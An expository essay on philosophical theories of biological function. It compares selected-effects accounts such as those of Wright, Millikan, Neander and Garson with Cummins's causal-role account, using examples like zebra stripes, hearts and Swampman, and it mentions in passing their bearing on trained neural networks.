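# Selection history or present disposition: theories of biological function and their application to trained neural networks

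## What function claims say and what a theory of function must explain

In biology, a function is what a part or trait of a living thing is for. The function of the heart is to pump blood, and the function of the kidneys is to clear waste from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) quotes the seventeenth-century physician William Harvey, who said the heart's chief function was to pump blood through the arteries to the extremities. Similar claims appear throughout modern physiology, medicine and the study of animal behaviour. Such claims are teleological, meaning that they explain or describe things by reference to purposes, functions or goals. Philosophers have argued since about 1960 over what makes these claims true, and much the same question now arises for the parts of trained neural networks.

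The heart makes a sound with every beat, as regularly as it pumps blood, but according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), making a noise is not one of its functions. Regularity therefore can't distinguish the two effects. Nor can just any kind of usefulness, because a doctor with a stethoscope can use the sound. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science whose 1959 essay helped start the modern debate, proposed that circulation is the function of the heartbeat because it secures conditions necessary for "the proper working of the organism", while the sound does not. This proposal classifies both effects correctly, but it depends heavily on the word "proper", and what counts as proper working is a large part of what a theory of function has to settle.

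### What a theory has to deliver

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three demands on a theory of function have become canonical, though not everyone accepts them. A theory should separate functions from accidental benefits, show how functions can explain something (on most accounts, why a trait is there), and allow for malfunction. Philosophers commonly add that it should fit what biologists say and do.

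The easiest demand to motivate is that a theory distinguish functions from accidents. Traits have many effects that are not their functions, even when those effects benefit somebody. Noses hold up glasses, and zebra stripes entertain people on safari. In *The Strangeness of Functions*, the philosopher Justin Garson uses this point to reject an answer he often hears from biologists, that a trait's function is just what it does. He also sets aside a loose sense of "function" that covers any effect, as when someone calls poor school results a function of malnutrition, because it leaves no room for accidents or breakdowns.

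Garson's main example of the link between functions and explanation is the work of the biologist Tim Caro and his colleagues. Their paper "The function of zebra stripes" argues that the stripes deter biting flies, though the matter remains controversial and rival proposals include camouflage, cooling and social cohesion. Garson is interested in how they framed the question. They compared five "functional hypotheses" and described the same five as factors that might have driven the evolution of the coat. They also collected data on where tsetse flies and predators had lived in the past, which they would hardly have needed if they cared only about what stripes do today. A later paper by the same group asks why the giant panda is black and white, which seems to be the same sort of question. So biologists who name a trait's function are, at least sometimes, explaining why the trait exists. Garson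 himself says only "sometimes". His examples concern animal markings and stretches of DNA, where questions of origin arise easily, whereas a physiologist who measures a heart's output may not be asking about its history.

A theory of function must also explain malfunction. A stomach that has shut down after a drug overdose cannot digest food, but digesting food is still its function. An item can therefore have a function that it cannot perform, and a theory that equates function with performance misses this. Philosophers call this feature the "normativity" of functions. Garson uses the term to mean only that things can malfunction, without implying values or obligations. Röhl and Jansen (2014), in *Why functions are not special dispositions*, discuss Franssen's suggestion that saying what an organ is "supposed to" do expresses only our rational expectations about how it will behave. They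 find this too weak, because people also expect a dropped stone to fall, though falling is not its function.

Some philosophers deny that a theory of biological function needs a notion of malfunction. Paul Sheldon Davies thinks naturalists should give it up, and Arno Wouters has complained that the philosophy of mind imposed it on the study of biology. Sullivan-Bissett (2016), in *Malfunction defended*, attributes the demand for this notion to the many philosophers who want to explain mental representation by appeal to biological function. On their view, roughly, what a mental state represents depends on what it is supposed to do. A theory of representation has to allow for misrepresentation, so it needs functions that things can fail to perform. Sullivan-Bissett separates this project from the attempt to understand actual biological research, and argues that an account of function may be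 adequate for one and inadequate for the other. If she is right, part of the disagreement over malfunction is about what a theory of function is for.

To test a theory of function against biology, Garson gives most weight to how biologists use the word "function" in sober scientific writing. He gives somewhat less to their practice. For example, medical researchers who call a trait dysfunctional are often marking it as something to treat or replace. He gives even less weight to intuitions, especially about science-fiction cases, and hardly any to the definitions biologists offer when asked, because people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. This is a fair point, but it also helps his case, since the definition he keeps hearing from biologists doesn't favor his theory.

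Some of these demands conflict. Röhl and Jansen compile a longer list, which requires a theory to cover artefacts as well as organisms, to allow for novel functions, and to make an item's function depend on its current performance rather than on "causally inert historical facts". They take the last requirement from Marc Artiga, who argued that it conflicts with the demand to explain malfunction. If a damaged heart still has the function of pumping, then its function cannot depend on what that heart is doing now. Röhl and Jansen keep the demand to explain malfunction and relax the requirement about current performance. Other philosophers do the opposite, and much of the disagreement between theories of function results from this choice.

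### The puzzle of backward causation

Suppose that zebras have stripes because stripes deter flies. This explains the stripes by their effect, but a zebra must have stripes before they can deter anything, so the explanation seems to put the effect before its cause. This is called the problem of backward causation. In 1988 the biologist Ernst Mayr listed it as one of four reasons why teleological notions remain controversial in biology. The other three are that these notions seem to bring in a special life-force, attribute a mind to things that have none, and conflict with mechanistic explanation.

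The puzzle goes away for things that people make or place. Garson imagines swallowing bacteria to raise the acidity of his gut. The bacteria are there because of what they do, but no effect has to precede its cause, since he swallowed them knowing what they do and wanting it done. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, gives the example of a sundial whose upright is there because it casts a shadow that tells the time. Strictly, he adds, the cause is the designer's belief about the shadow and not the shadow itself. In a second version, the upright is a stone that fell from a ruined building and lodged in a mosaic, and the local people have told the time by it for centuries. They are right about its function, but the function doesn't explain why the stone is there, because nobody put it there.

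One explanation of why hearts have a function is that God designed them. William Paley's *Natural Theology* (1802) gave the most influential version of this answer, and it still has defenders. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues that functions require a designer, that nature contains functions, and that nature therefore has a designer. Michael Ruse agrees that functions require design but concludes that organisms, strictly speaking, have no functions. In his view, biologists who speak of functions are engaged in a make-believe that helps them discover things.

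Hempel denied that a function explains why anything is there, partly on logical grounds. The premises that an animal needs circulation and that a heart would supply it do not imply that the animal has a heart, because an artificial pump would also do. Changing the second premise to "only a heart would supply it" makes the inference valid, but the premise is then false. Ernest Nagel, the other founder of the modern debate, defended the stronger premise for cases such as chlorophyll, which, as far as anyone knows, green plants need for photosynthesis. Cummins replies that the function of the left kidney is to clear waste from the blood, yet a person with a sound right kidney can do without the left one. Hempel attributed the feeling that functions are explanatory to hindsight, since anyone who asks about the heart already knows that it is there.

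Darwin's theory seemed to offer something better. If Caro's hypothesis is true, some ancestors of today's zebras were more striped than others and passed this difference on to their offspring. Flies bit the more striped animals less, so fewer of them fell sick and they left more descendants, until the whole population had stripes. Each cause in this history comes before its effect. The explanation seemed circular because it did not distinguish the stripes that deterred flies, which were on earlier animals, from the stripes to be explained, which are on later ones. Similarly, animals now have hearts partly because pumping by ancestral hearts helped animals survive and breed, whereas the sound of those hearts did not. Selection history thus appears both to solve the puzzle about time and to distinguish a trait's function from its accidental effects.

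Darwin's contemporaries disagreed about whether he had abolished teleology or made it respectable, and scholars still do. Michael Ghiselin credits him with "getting rid of teleology". James Lennox calls him a teleologist, and Darwin did write of "final causes" in his notebooks and throughout his life. *A Plea for the Plurality of Function* (Cheng 2016) takes its epigraph from a letter to the botanist Alphonse de Candolle, in which Darwin remarked that anyone who tries to make out the use of a structure finds it hard to avoid the word "purpose". The main question for theories of function is whether a claim about the heart's function is a claim about natural selection. One can doubt that it is and still accept that natural selection explains why there are hearts. Harvey described the heart's function without knowingly making any claim about natural selection.

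### Why is it there, and how does it work?

Cummins thinks that philosophers had misidentified what functions explain. In his view, what the heart does helps explain how the animal circulates its blood, but it cannot explain why the heart is there. We explain why a part is there by giving the causes of its presence, whereas we explain how the system containing it works by listing what its parts contribute.

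People reason from what a system does to what it must contain, and it is easy to mistake that inference for an explanation of why the part is there. A botanist who knows that a plant is photosynthesising can safely conclude that it has chlorophyll. Cummins accepts this inference but denies that it explains why the plant has chlorophyll. The inference is safe because chlorophyll explains photosynthesis. Similarly, one can work out a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height.

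Biologists have their own, finer division. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, distinguished four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved. The question about survival fits neither of the two above, because a researcher can measure how much a behaviour helps an animal survive today without knowing how it works or where it came from.

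### Functions of parts and goals of wholes

A paper on "the function of zebra stripes" makes sense, but one on "the function of zebras" would baffle its readers. Garson takes this to show that functions belong to the features of a system and not to the system itself. Features include behaviour as well as organs, and groups have them too, such as the V-formation of a flock of geese. What counts as a system depends on the level one is considering, since a cell has working parts and is itself a working part of an animal. Restricting functions to features makes the honeycomb a difficult case, because it surely has a function for bees but is not a feature of any bee. Garson assigns the biological function to the comb-making behaviour instead, and says that the comb has a function only in the way that an engine or a clay pot does.

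Whole organisms have goals rather than functions. A goal here is an end towards which an organism's behaviour tends. A mammal, for example, has the goal of keeping its body temperature steady in hot and cold weather, and sweating has the function of cooling the animal. The distinction matters because an organism can still achieve a goal when one of its parts fails to perform its function. If one kidney fails, the body goes on clearing waste with the other.

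The biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomic" in 1958 for systems that behave in this goal-directed way. He wanted biologists to be able to describe such behaviour without committing themselves to Aristotle's final causes, the purposes for which things happen. The term only labels the behaviour, so a biologist who calls a mammal teleonomic still has to explain how it keeps its temperature steady and how it came to have that ability.

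### Two families of answer

On etiological accounts, an item's function depends on the causal history that explains why the item exists or persists. Larry Wright gave the classic statement in 1973, and most of his successors narrow the relevant history to a history of selection. On such an account, the heart is for pumping because pumping kept hearts in existence. Finding out what a trait is for therefore requires finding out about its past, as Caro tried to do with his old records of flies. Two physically identical organs could have different functions if their histories differed.

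Dispositional accounts make functions, or goals, depend on what a system is now disposed to do, whatever its history. The best known is Cummins's, on which the heart's function is its contribution to a capacity of the animal that contains it. Other versions define function by the item's contribution to survival, reproduction or some goal of the organism. Zuber (2025), in *Forward-Looking Concept Functions and the Function/Accident Distinction*, sorts dispositional accounts into "presentist" ones, based on what a part contributes now, and "forward-looking" ones, based on its good effects on the system's future. On either kind, finding out what a trait is for requires studying the working organism but not its ancestry. A mutation that first appeared last week can already have a function if it makes the right sort of contribution.

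## Selected-effects accounts: function fixed by the history of selection

The selected-effects account began with Wright's 1973 article. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, judged that the article had turned the debate in a new direction and that much of the work since had refined Wright's idea, including work by people who denied refining it.

Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and if Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping is a consequence of their being there, so pumping blood is their function. The second condition excludes cases like the oxygen in blood. Oxygen is there because it combines readily with haemoglobin, but this combining is how it comes to be there, not a result of its being there. Wright thought it would be silly to call this its function. He wanted a single formula that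 covered both organs and machines and that a creationist could accept as readily as a Darwinian, so he did not restrict the kind of causal history that "because" could cover.

In *Wright on functions* (1976), Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample that exploits this lack of restriction. A scientist is piping a poisonous gas to a piece of equipment when the hose springs a leak. The gas knocks him out before he can mend the hose, so the leak stays. The leak releases gas, and it persists because it does so, since a harmless leak would not have stopped the repair. On Wright's analysis, then, the function of the leak is to release gas, which nobody would say about a leak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a similar case that Wright conceded in 2010. A man's grip on a pole lets a current run through him, and the current prevents him from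 letting go. Wright responded by requiring that the consequence be a "virtue", which for natural selection means that it must be adaptive.

The analysis also has trouble with malfunction. If Z must be a consequence of X's being there, a heart that has stopped beating seems to have no function, because its presence no longer results in pumping.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander dealt with both problems by looking at earlier items of the same kind and counting only a history of selection. In Millikan's 1984 version, functions belong to members of "reproductively established families", roughly, lineages of copies. One thing copies another when it shares some character with the original and would have differed in that respect if the original had. Genes form such families directly. Millikan counts hearts as forming them indirectly, because copied genes build a heart even though it is not a copy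 of a parent's heart. A heart has the function of pumping because earlier hearts pumped and later ones exist partly for that reason. The leak in the hose has no function because it is not a copy of any earlier leak.

An effect is not a trait's function just because it once helped an ancestor survive. In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru imagines a pig whose eerie ears scared off a wolf in the moonlight. The pig survived to breed, and its descendants have ears partly because of that night. Millikan asks how many drivers a love of speed would have to save by luck before it acquired a function, and she thinks that only a requirement of selection gives a principled answer. Scaring wolves never caused pigs with eerie ears to out-reproduce other pigs, so it is not a function of their ears.

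Millikan also allows a device to get its function from whatever produced it. A chameleon's colour-changing mechanisms have the function of hiding it wherever it is. If it stands against a shade of green that none of its ancestors encountered, the pigment pattern that forms on its skin has the "derived" function of hiding it against that green, though selection never favoured that pattern. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, points out that a producing device working in abnormal conditions can make a malformed product that is unable to perform its function. Capraru objects that functions inherited from selected ancestors and functions derived from a producer have too little in common to count as one kind. This is a fair challenge to the theory's unity, but it does not show that Millikan has misclassified the chameleon's pattern.

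Neander's 1991 definition covers only physiology. On this definition, an item's proper function is to do whatever earlier items of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genotype that the item expresses. (Inclusive fitness is an organism's reproductive success together with its effect on the success of its relatives.) Because the definition assigns functions by type, it allows for malfunction. A failing heart is still a heart, and its ancestry gives it the function of pumping even if its present condition prevents it from doing so. Neander thinks physiologists rely on this notion of function whether or not they mention evolution.

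Bence Nanay has objected that this is circular, because biologists often sort organs into types by their functions. Neander and Alex Rosenberg reply that one can first trace the lineage by following inheritance from parent to offspring, and then divide it where selection for a given effect began or ended, without knowing the function in advance.

Another difficulty is that Harvey knew the function of the heart before anyone knew about natural selection, which is hard to explain if "function" means "selected effect". Millikan answers that this is a theoretical definition, like the claim that water is H2O, and not a description of what people have in mind when they use the word. People could recognise water long before anyone knew its chemistry. Garson agrees, but he still checks the definition against biologists' usage, because a poor fit would suggest that it had picked out the wrong thing.

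### Zebra stripes through the definition

Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, adopts Marc Artiga's definition of selection, which has four conditions. Caro's hypothesis that zebra stripes deter flies can illustrate them. First, offspring must tend to resemble their parents, as striped zebras tend to have striped foals. Second, individuals must have differed in whether they had a trait with the effect in question, so some ancestral zebras must have had coats that deterred flies while others did not. Third, the protected zebras must have left more offspring. Fourth, the protection must have helped cause this. If striped zebras left more offspring only because the same genes gave them better teeth, the fourth condition fails, and deterring flies is not the function of the stripes even if they do it well.

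All four conditions concern the past. In a zoo without flies, a zebra's stripes still have the function of deterring flies. If a zebra's coat is too smudged to deter flies, its stripes still have that function but fail to perform it. Garson compares having a function to being someone's sibling or being an igneous rock, since each depends on how the thing came about and not on what it can do now.

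This makes functions harder to establish than effects. A good experiment could show that flies avoid landing on stripes, but not that zebras with poorer stripes once left fewer foals. Caro and his colleagues looked for indirect evidence by comparing species and subspecies of the horse family. They found more striping where biting flies are a greater nuisance, and no consistent support for the rival hypotheses. Brenda Larison and her colleagues disputed this in 2015. They studied only plains zebras, whose stripes are bold in some regions and faint in others, and tested 29 environmental variables against the pattern. Temperature predicted much of the variation, and they found no evidence that flies or predators explained it. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, since the reason zebras have stripes and horses don't need not be the reason some zebras have bolder stripes than others.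 But both teams inferred past selection from where animals live, and on a selected-effects account the function of the stripes remains open until someone establishes which effect selection favoured.

Garson claims only that the function of stripes helps explain why they occur in a zebra population at all, not why all zebras have them. A trait that selection keeps rare can still have a function. In the ruff, a wading bird, about 1 per cent of males mimic females, and the features of this rare form have functions. Garson also follows the philosopher Elliott Sober in doubting that selection explains why any particular zebra has stripes. Inheritance and development explain that, while selection explains why there are many striped zebras.

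### How recent the selection must be

Emus have wings partly because their ancestors flew. If any past selection were enough to fix a function, an emu's wings would still be for flying. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, raise this objection to the simplest version of the theory, using the wings of ostriches and the eyes of blind cavefish as examples. In 1994 Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that functions are the effects that explain why selection has *recently* maintained a trait, and Paul Griffiths had made a similar proposal the year before. An emu's wings count as vestigial on this view because no bird in the recent lineage has benefited from flying with them. The restriction also allows functions to change. Feathers seem to have kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any animal to fly, and they took on the function of flight once selection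 began to favour them for it.

Selection continues after every member of a species has a trait, because it removes harmful mutations as they arise. Hearts have therefore undergone plenty of recent selection. Deciding what counts as "recent" is harder. Griffiths suggested a period long enough, given the mutation rate and population size, for a useless trait to have noticeably degenerated. Capraru replies that a useless trait may persist because its gene is close to a useful one, or because the same gene has another important effect. He also asks why the mutation rate or population size should bear on whether a trait still has its function. He thinks a function fades as past performances stop helping to explain the present trait. That seems right about the emu, but it doesn't specify when a function is lost either.

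Philip Kitcher devised a case that poses a problem for any account requiring recent selection. A moth's wing pattern camouflages it, and selection favoured the pattern long ago. Recently a few moths with even better camouflage appeared, but insecticide happened to kill them all, so the old pattern has persisted by luck rather than selection. Most people would still say that the pattern is for camouflage. Godfrey-Smith accepts that it would not be, and that many ordinary function statements may turn out false if inertia preserves traits more often than biologists suppose. Peter Schwartz tries to avoid this result by letting a trait keep its function through a period without variation as long as it remains useful. His amendment gives the more natural verdict, but it makes function depend partly on present usefulness instead of on history alone.

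### Selection of a trait and selection for an effect

Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* explains why the redness of hearts has no function, even though organisms with red hearts out-reproduced those that came before them. He illustrates it with a child's toy in which balls of different sizes and colours fall through levels with progressively smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they are all green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size. A larger green ball would have stuck, whereas a small red one would have gone through. Selection for a property therefore requires that the property cause the success. Redness spread as a by-product of selection for pumping, just as "silent" genetic changes spread because they sit in a useful gene.

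García-Valdecasas and Deacon argue that a selected-effects theory cannot separate useful traits from neutral ones that reproduction merely passes on. Their argument is directed at what they call "bare" versions of the theory, which require only that a trait descend from items with the same effect. It has little force against a version that includes Sober's distinction, since a neutral trait by definition made no difference to reproduction.

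The distinction helps less when several descriptions fit the same causal history. A frog shoots out its tongue at passing flies, and also at small lead pellets. Selection may have favoured the reflex for catching flies, for catching small dark moving things, or for catching food. In the ponds where frogs evolved, these descriptions covered much the same objects, because most small dark moving things were edible flies. Sober's question about the toy was whether colour or size made the difference. In the frog's case, darkness and movement set off the tongue and nourishment kept the frog alive, so each made a difference at a different point in the process. A frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake if the reflex is for catching flies, but has acted correctly if it is for catching small dark moving things. Jerry Fodor, a critic of the selected-effects approach to the mind, concluded that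 a history of selection cannot decide between these two descriptions.

Fred Dretske, who wanted to explain mental content in terms of function, found the same problem in some marine bacteria. These bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them down towards magnetic north and away from oxygenated water, which kills them. A bar magnet held above them can lead them up into that water. This is an error only if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are working perfectly. The magnets indicated the mud by indicating the field, so selection for indicating the mud was also selection for indicating the field.

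Selected-effects theorists disagree about what the frog's visual signal represents. Millikan says it represents food, because that is what the systems that use the signal needed from it. Neander says it represents small, dark, moving things, because those are what the visual system could respond to. The disagreement hardly matters for most of biology, since one can say that the reflex catches food by striking at small dark things and treat both as functions. But anyone who needs a single answer about what a state represents needs some further principle in addition to the history of selection.

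### Selection without reproduction

Neurons do not have offspring, so if only things that reproduce or copy themselves can acquire functions through selection, a connection in a person's brain can have no new function except one derived from evolved mechanisms. Garson regards this restriction as arbitrary. In his generalized version of the selected-effects theory, a function of a trait is an activity that caused it to reproduce more, or last longer, than others in a population. Traits keep any function they have under the traditional theory, and some things also gain functions during a single lifetime.

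Garson, in *How to be a function pluralist*, lists trial-and-error learning, antibody selection and neural selection among the processes that can create functions. In learning, an infant may try several cries and find that the most piercing one brings its father. His response reinforces that cry, the others drop away, and the piercing cry acquires the function of attracting him. The immune system makes a vast range of antibodies more or less at random, removes those that would bind to the body's own tissue, and multiplies those that happen to fit an invader. In the developing brain, neurons form more connections than will survive, and those whose signals tend to coincide persist while others disappear. The immune case is the closest to natural selection, since the cells that make a successful antibody multiply. The neural case most clearly needs Garson's extension, because surviving connections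 persist without multiplying.

Garson argues for the extension by saying that lasting longer because of an effect explains a thing's presence just as out-reproducing rivals does, and that the thing can still fail later in either case. If those are the reasons for accepting the traditional theory, they also support the wider one. Harriet Fagerberg objects that the wider theory yields conflicting functions. A brain's reward system might have the evolved function of making a person seek food and sex, but acquire through learning the function of making that person seek cocaine instead. Garson accepts the conflict and finds it interesting. He adds that the traditional theory has such conflicts too, because selection can favour aggression in individual water striders but work against it in groups.

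The more persistent objection concerns a beach with hard and soft stones, where the waves wear away the soft ones until only the hard ones remain. The hard stones last longer because they are hard, so the generalized theory seems to imply that their hardness is *for* resisting the waves and that a hard stone that wears away has malfunctioned. Garson first replied that selection happens in a population, whose members affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing, whereas how quickly one stone on a beach wears down does not affect the others. Neander then suggested a pile of stones that grind against each other in the surf. Garson answered that each stone in a pile affects only its neighbours, while members of a population interact with many others. His critics responded with a rockfall, in which all the stones smash into one another on the way down, and with a machine for polishing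 stones.

Peter Schulte's explanation is that stones do not compete. When two hungry mice run for the same food pellet, the faster mouse harms the slower one by the same act that benefits itself. A hard stone that grinds down a soft one gains nothing and wears itself down too. Garson accepts most of this but thinks the criterion is still too broad, since an animal that fouls a pool while drinking harms others in the course of helping itself, yet is not thereby competing with them. He says competitors need something to compete over. He also sees no reason to exclude cooperation. In his revised definition, a population consists of individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects because their use of common resources affects each other's ability to use them. Mice and neurons can meet this condition, but tumbling stones do not because they use up no resources.

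The revision excludes the stones, but it is less clear whether it excludes everything it should. Garson notes that the traditional theory faces a similar objection from Mark Bedau, who argued that clay crystals can undergo a kind of natural selection. Crystals that draw on the same dissolved minerals would appear to share a resource. The revision may also exclude too much. Richard Lewontin described two strains of bacteria that multiply at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other, and he counted this as natural selection. On Garson's definition they do not form a population, so whatever makes one strain multiply faster acquires no function from doing so. Biologists use several definitions of a population, and Pierrick Bourrat thinks Garson's choice of one is arbitrary. Garson defends it by arguing that functions are supposed to be independent of anyone's interests, and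 that a population defined by causal interaction does not depend on where an investigator draws a boundary. The population requirement also makes it uncertain whether the account extends to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights during training.

### New mutations and Swampman

Suppose a mutation lets one animal digest a food that poisons its relatives, and the animal thrives on it from the first meal. On any selected-effects account, the new trait has no function yet because it has no history of selection. Garson accepts this and says that nothing in biology has a function until it has been through a few rounds of selection. García-Valdecasas and Deacon find it strange that the trait gains a function only in some later generation, even though it does the same thing for the descendants as it did for the first animal.

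Defenders usually reply that a benefit alone is not a function. Bertrand Russell's smoking once saved his life, because it put him in the smoking section of a plane whose non-smoking passengers died in a crash, and no one thinks that this gave his smoking a function. Defenders can accept that the mutant's enzyme is useful, and even that it increases fitness, while denying that it is there because it is useful. This is consistent, and it fits the idea that functions explain why traits exist. But Russell's luck was a single event, whereas the enzyme will help whenever the animal eats that food, so the theory still seems to leave out something that biologists care about. Garson's generalized version lets new behaviour and new neural connections acquire functions within a lifetime, but it doesn't give the first mutant's enzyme a function.

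In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman's heart pumps blood as well as Davidson's did, but it has no ancestors, so on a selected-effects account pumping is not its function, and it would not be malfunctioning if it stopped. If selected functions also explain mental content, Swampman has no beliefs, at least when he first appears, although he speaks and acts just as Davidson would have.

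Many people find these verdicts incredible. Capraru accepts that Swampman's organs have no functions and refers to Neander for an argument that this is less counterintuitive than it sounds. David Papineau gave a fuller reply in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), which defends the teleosemantic theory of content. He argues that the theory is about what beliefs actually are, which people discover by investigation, and not about everything they can imagine. An imaginary liquid that fills lakes and quenches thirst but is not H2O is no evidence against the chemistry of water, because it does not exist. Swampman is no evidence against the theory for the same reason. If beings like him did turn up and lived among people as apparent believers, Papineau's reply would no longer work, because something without a history would actually be playing the role of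 a belief.

The same reply works for hearts. But it only removes an objection, and someone still has to show on other grounds that actual functions are selected effects. The reply is also weaker against real cases. A new mutation that works well without the relevant history differs from Swampman only in degree, and biologists do encounter such mutations.

### The charge that functions are causes

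García-Valdecasas and Deacon also raise an objection that they think applies to every version of the theory, including Garson's. They argue that natural selection does no physical work. It acts like a sieve that lets some variants through and holds others back, while organisms do all the work of growing hearts, pumping blood and producing more offspring than will survive. A heart's function should therefore depend on what the heart does for the animal now, since selection responds to that. In their view, defining function by selection gets the order wrong, because selection presupposes that something was already functioning. They conclude that the theory leads to an infinite regress, in which each selected effect counts as functional only by reference to an earlier one.

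The charge of regress seems to rest on a premise that the theory does not need, namely that pumping must already have been the function of earlier hearts for later hearts to acquire it. The theory requires only that earlier hearts pumped and that the pumping helped their owners to reproduce. The series begins with the first organ that pushed fluid around a body, which had that effect but no function. Its descendants acquired a function when selection favoured them for that effect. The theory is also compatible with García-Valdecasas and Deacon's point that beneficial traits often disappear because slightly better ones replace them, as happened to the simple precursors of the eye. Those precursors had functions while they lasted, provided that they had themselves once prevailed over something worse.

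Their complaint that selected functions do nothing has more merit. A heart's ancestry does not help it pump blood, and a surgeon can find out how a heart works without learning where hearts came from. Garson would agree, since on his view a heart's history determines what its function is, while its present dispositions determine whether it can perform that function. He claims only that the history is part of the explanation of why hearts exist. Rama makes a related argument from developmental biology, that selection can preserve a useful trait only after development has produced it, so selection alone does not explain the trait's origin. Most selected-effects theorists, including Neander, claim to explain only why a trait persists.

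García-Valdecasas and Deacon want a single theory that explains both what an organ is for and how it works. Neander and Garson think biologists use "function" in two senses, and they offer selected effects as an account of only one. In the other sense, which Neander calls "minimal", the function of a kneecap is the movement it permits, whatever the kneecap's history. A crushed kneecap that no longer permits the movement now does different things, but it is not malfunctioning in this sense.

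## Causal-role accounts: function as contribution to a system's capacity

On a causal-role account, a part's function is whatever it does that helps explain how a larger system does something, so finding out how a heart moves blood is enough to discover its function. The standard version is still Cummins's, published in 1975.

### Cummins's analysis

Cummins describes two ways of explaining what a thing can do. The first applies a general law. Archimedes' principle, for example, explains why objects that weigh less than the water they displace rise when released under water. The second breaks a capacity down into simpler ones. An assembly line can make its product because each station can perform one small task and the tasks happen in the right order. A worker on the line can do many things, but his function there is the task we cite to explain how the line makes its product. Cummins thinks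 that talk of functions belongs with the second kind of explanation, in biology as much as in factories.

On his definition, a part *x* has the function of doing *φ* in a system *s*, relative to an analysis *A*, if *x* can do *φ* in *s* and *A* adequately explains how *s* can do *ψ*, partly by mentioning that *x* can do *φ*. Craver's *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy* (2001) fills in these five variables for the heart's part in circulation. The last column of the table does the same for diagnosis by stethoscope.

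| Variable | Stands for | Circulation | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | the part | the heart | the heart |
| *φ* | what the part can do | pump blood | make sounds that change when a valve leaks |
| *s* | the containing system | the circulatory system | patient, stethoscope and doctor |
| *ψ* | the capacity to be explained | delivering oxygen and calories to the tissues | detecting a leaking valve |
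| *A* | the analysis linking them | the heart pumps, arteries carry the blood, valves keep it moving one way, kidneys filter it | the leak alters the sound, the stethoscope carries it, the doctor recognises it |

The heart's sound has a function in the last column but not in the one before it, though the heart is the same in both. Frankfurt and Poole pointed out in 1966 that heart sounds contribute to health because doctors use them. This was a problem for Hempel, who wanted to deny the sounds any function, but Cummins can accept it. He says "the heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong only because people take the circulation of blood as the background and nobody uses the noise to explain anything of interest. If psychologists explained some state of mind by the heart's regular thumping, the phrase wouldn't sound odd.

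The definition also explains why it is strange to ask for the function of a whole animal. An animal has a function in this sense only if one treats it as part of something larger, such as a hive or an ecosystem.

Cummins rejects the proposal that functions always contribute to health and survival, which would remove the choice of capacity. He replies that in some species of salmon the working of the sex organs kills the animal. Survival of the species is a better candidate, but he thinks it fails too. If pigeons lived somewhere with plenty of food and no predators, flying might only waste their energy, but their wings would still enable them to fly and an anatomist would still want to know how.

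### What the account does not explain

Cummins's account doesn't explain why a part is there, and in 1975 he argued that natural selection can't explain it either. His example was the contractile vacuole, a small sac that expels excess water from single-celled organisms living in fresh water. Some marine species have the sac too, though their problem is losing water. Cummins inferred that the sac is there for the same reason in both groups, so the reason cannot be that it expels excess water in fresh water. In his view, an organism has a vacuole because its inherited genetic plan specifies one. The success of its ancestors affects how many organisms inherit the plan but not what the plan specifies.

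McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, objects that this argument misrepresents how evolutionary explanations use functions. Sober's distinction between individuals and populations settles part of the dispute. Cummins has a good case that selection doesn't explain why any particular organism has a vacuole, but selection can still explain why organisms with vacuoles are common, and he himself allows that it eliminates bad plans. If the marine vacuole is left over from ancestors that lived in fresh water, it may also be no harder for a selected-effects theorist to account for than the emu's wing. The argument therefore shows that one can explain how the vacuole works without its history, but not that history is irrelevant to every sort of function.

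Because the account leaves out history, it also easily assigns functions in cases where selected-effects accounts have trouble. The first mutant's enzyme has a function from the first time the mutant feeds, and Swampman's heart functions as a pump as soon as it starts to beat.

### How anatomists use it

Cummins mostly had psychology in mind and offered little evidence that biologists use "function" in his sense. In *Function Without Purpose* (1994), the philosopher Ron Amundson and the biologist George Lauder supplied some evidence from functional anatomy, the study of how bones, muscles and other structures work together.

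Their main example is a fish whose jaw can crush things. An anatomist explains this capacity by listing what the parts do. One muscle contracts and pulls a bone into position. The bone then supports one direction of a rolling, grinding movement, which also depends on other muscles acting at the right moment. The muscle's function is its contribution to the jaw's capacity to crush. The anatomist may have chosen to study the jaw because the fish eats snails, but the analysis doesn't refer to snails. If the fish also turned out to use its jaw to make mating sounds, anatomists might test the muscle under new conditions, but they would not revise their earlier findings about what it does.

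In a classic 1965 paper, the anatomists Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert go further. They count all the physical and chemical properties that arise from an item's form as its functions, provided that the description doesn't mention the animal's environment. They call what the animal uses the item for in its environment its "biological role". On their view it makes sense to test a muscle at 40 per cent of its resting length even if it never contracts by more than 10 per cent in the living animal. Cummins would give no function to a capacity that doesn't help explain what the system does. Bock cared about unused capacities because they can become useful later in evolution, and selection cannot have favoured a muscle for something it has never done. Lauder's own definition, like that of many anatomists, covers only what structures actually do.

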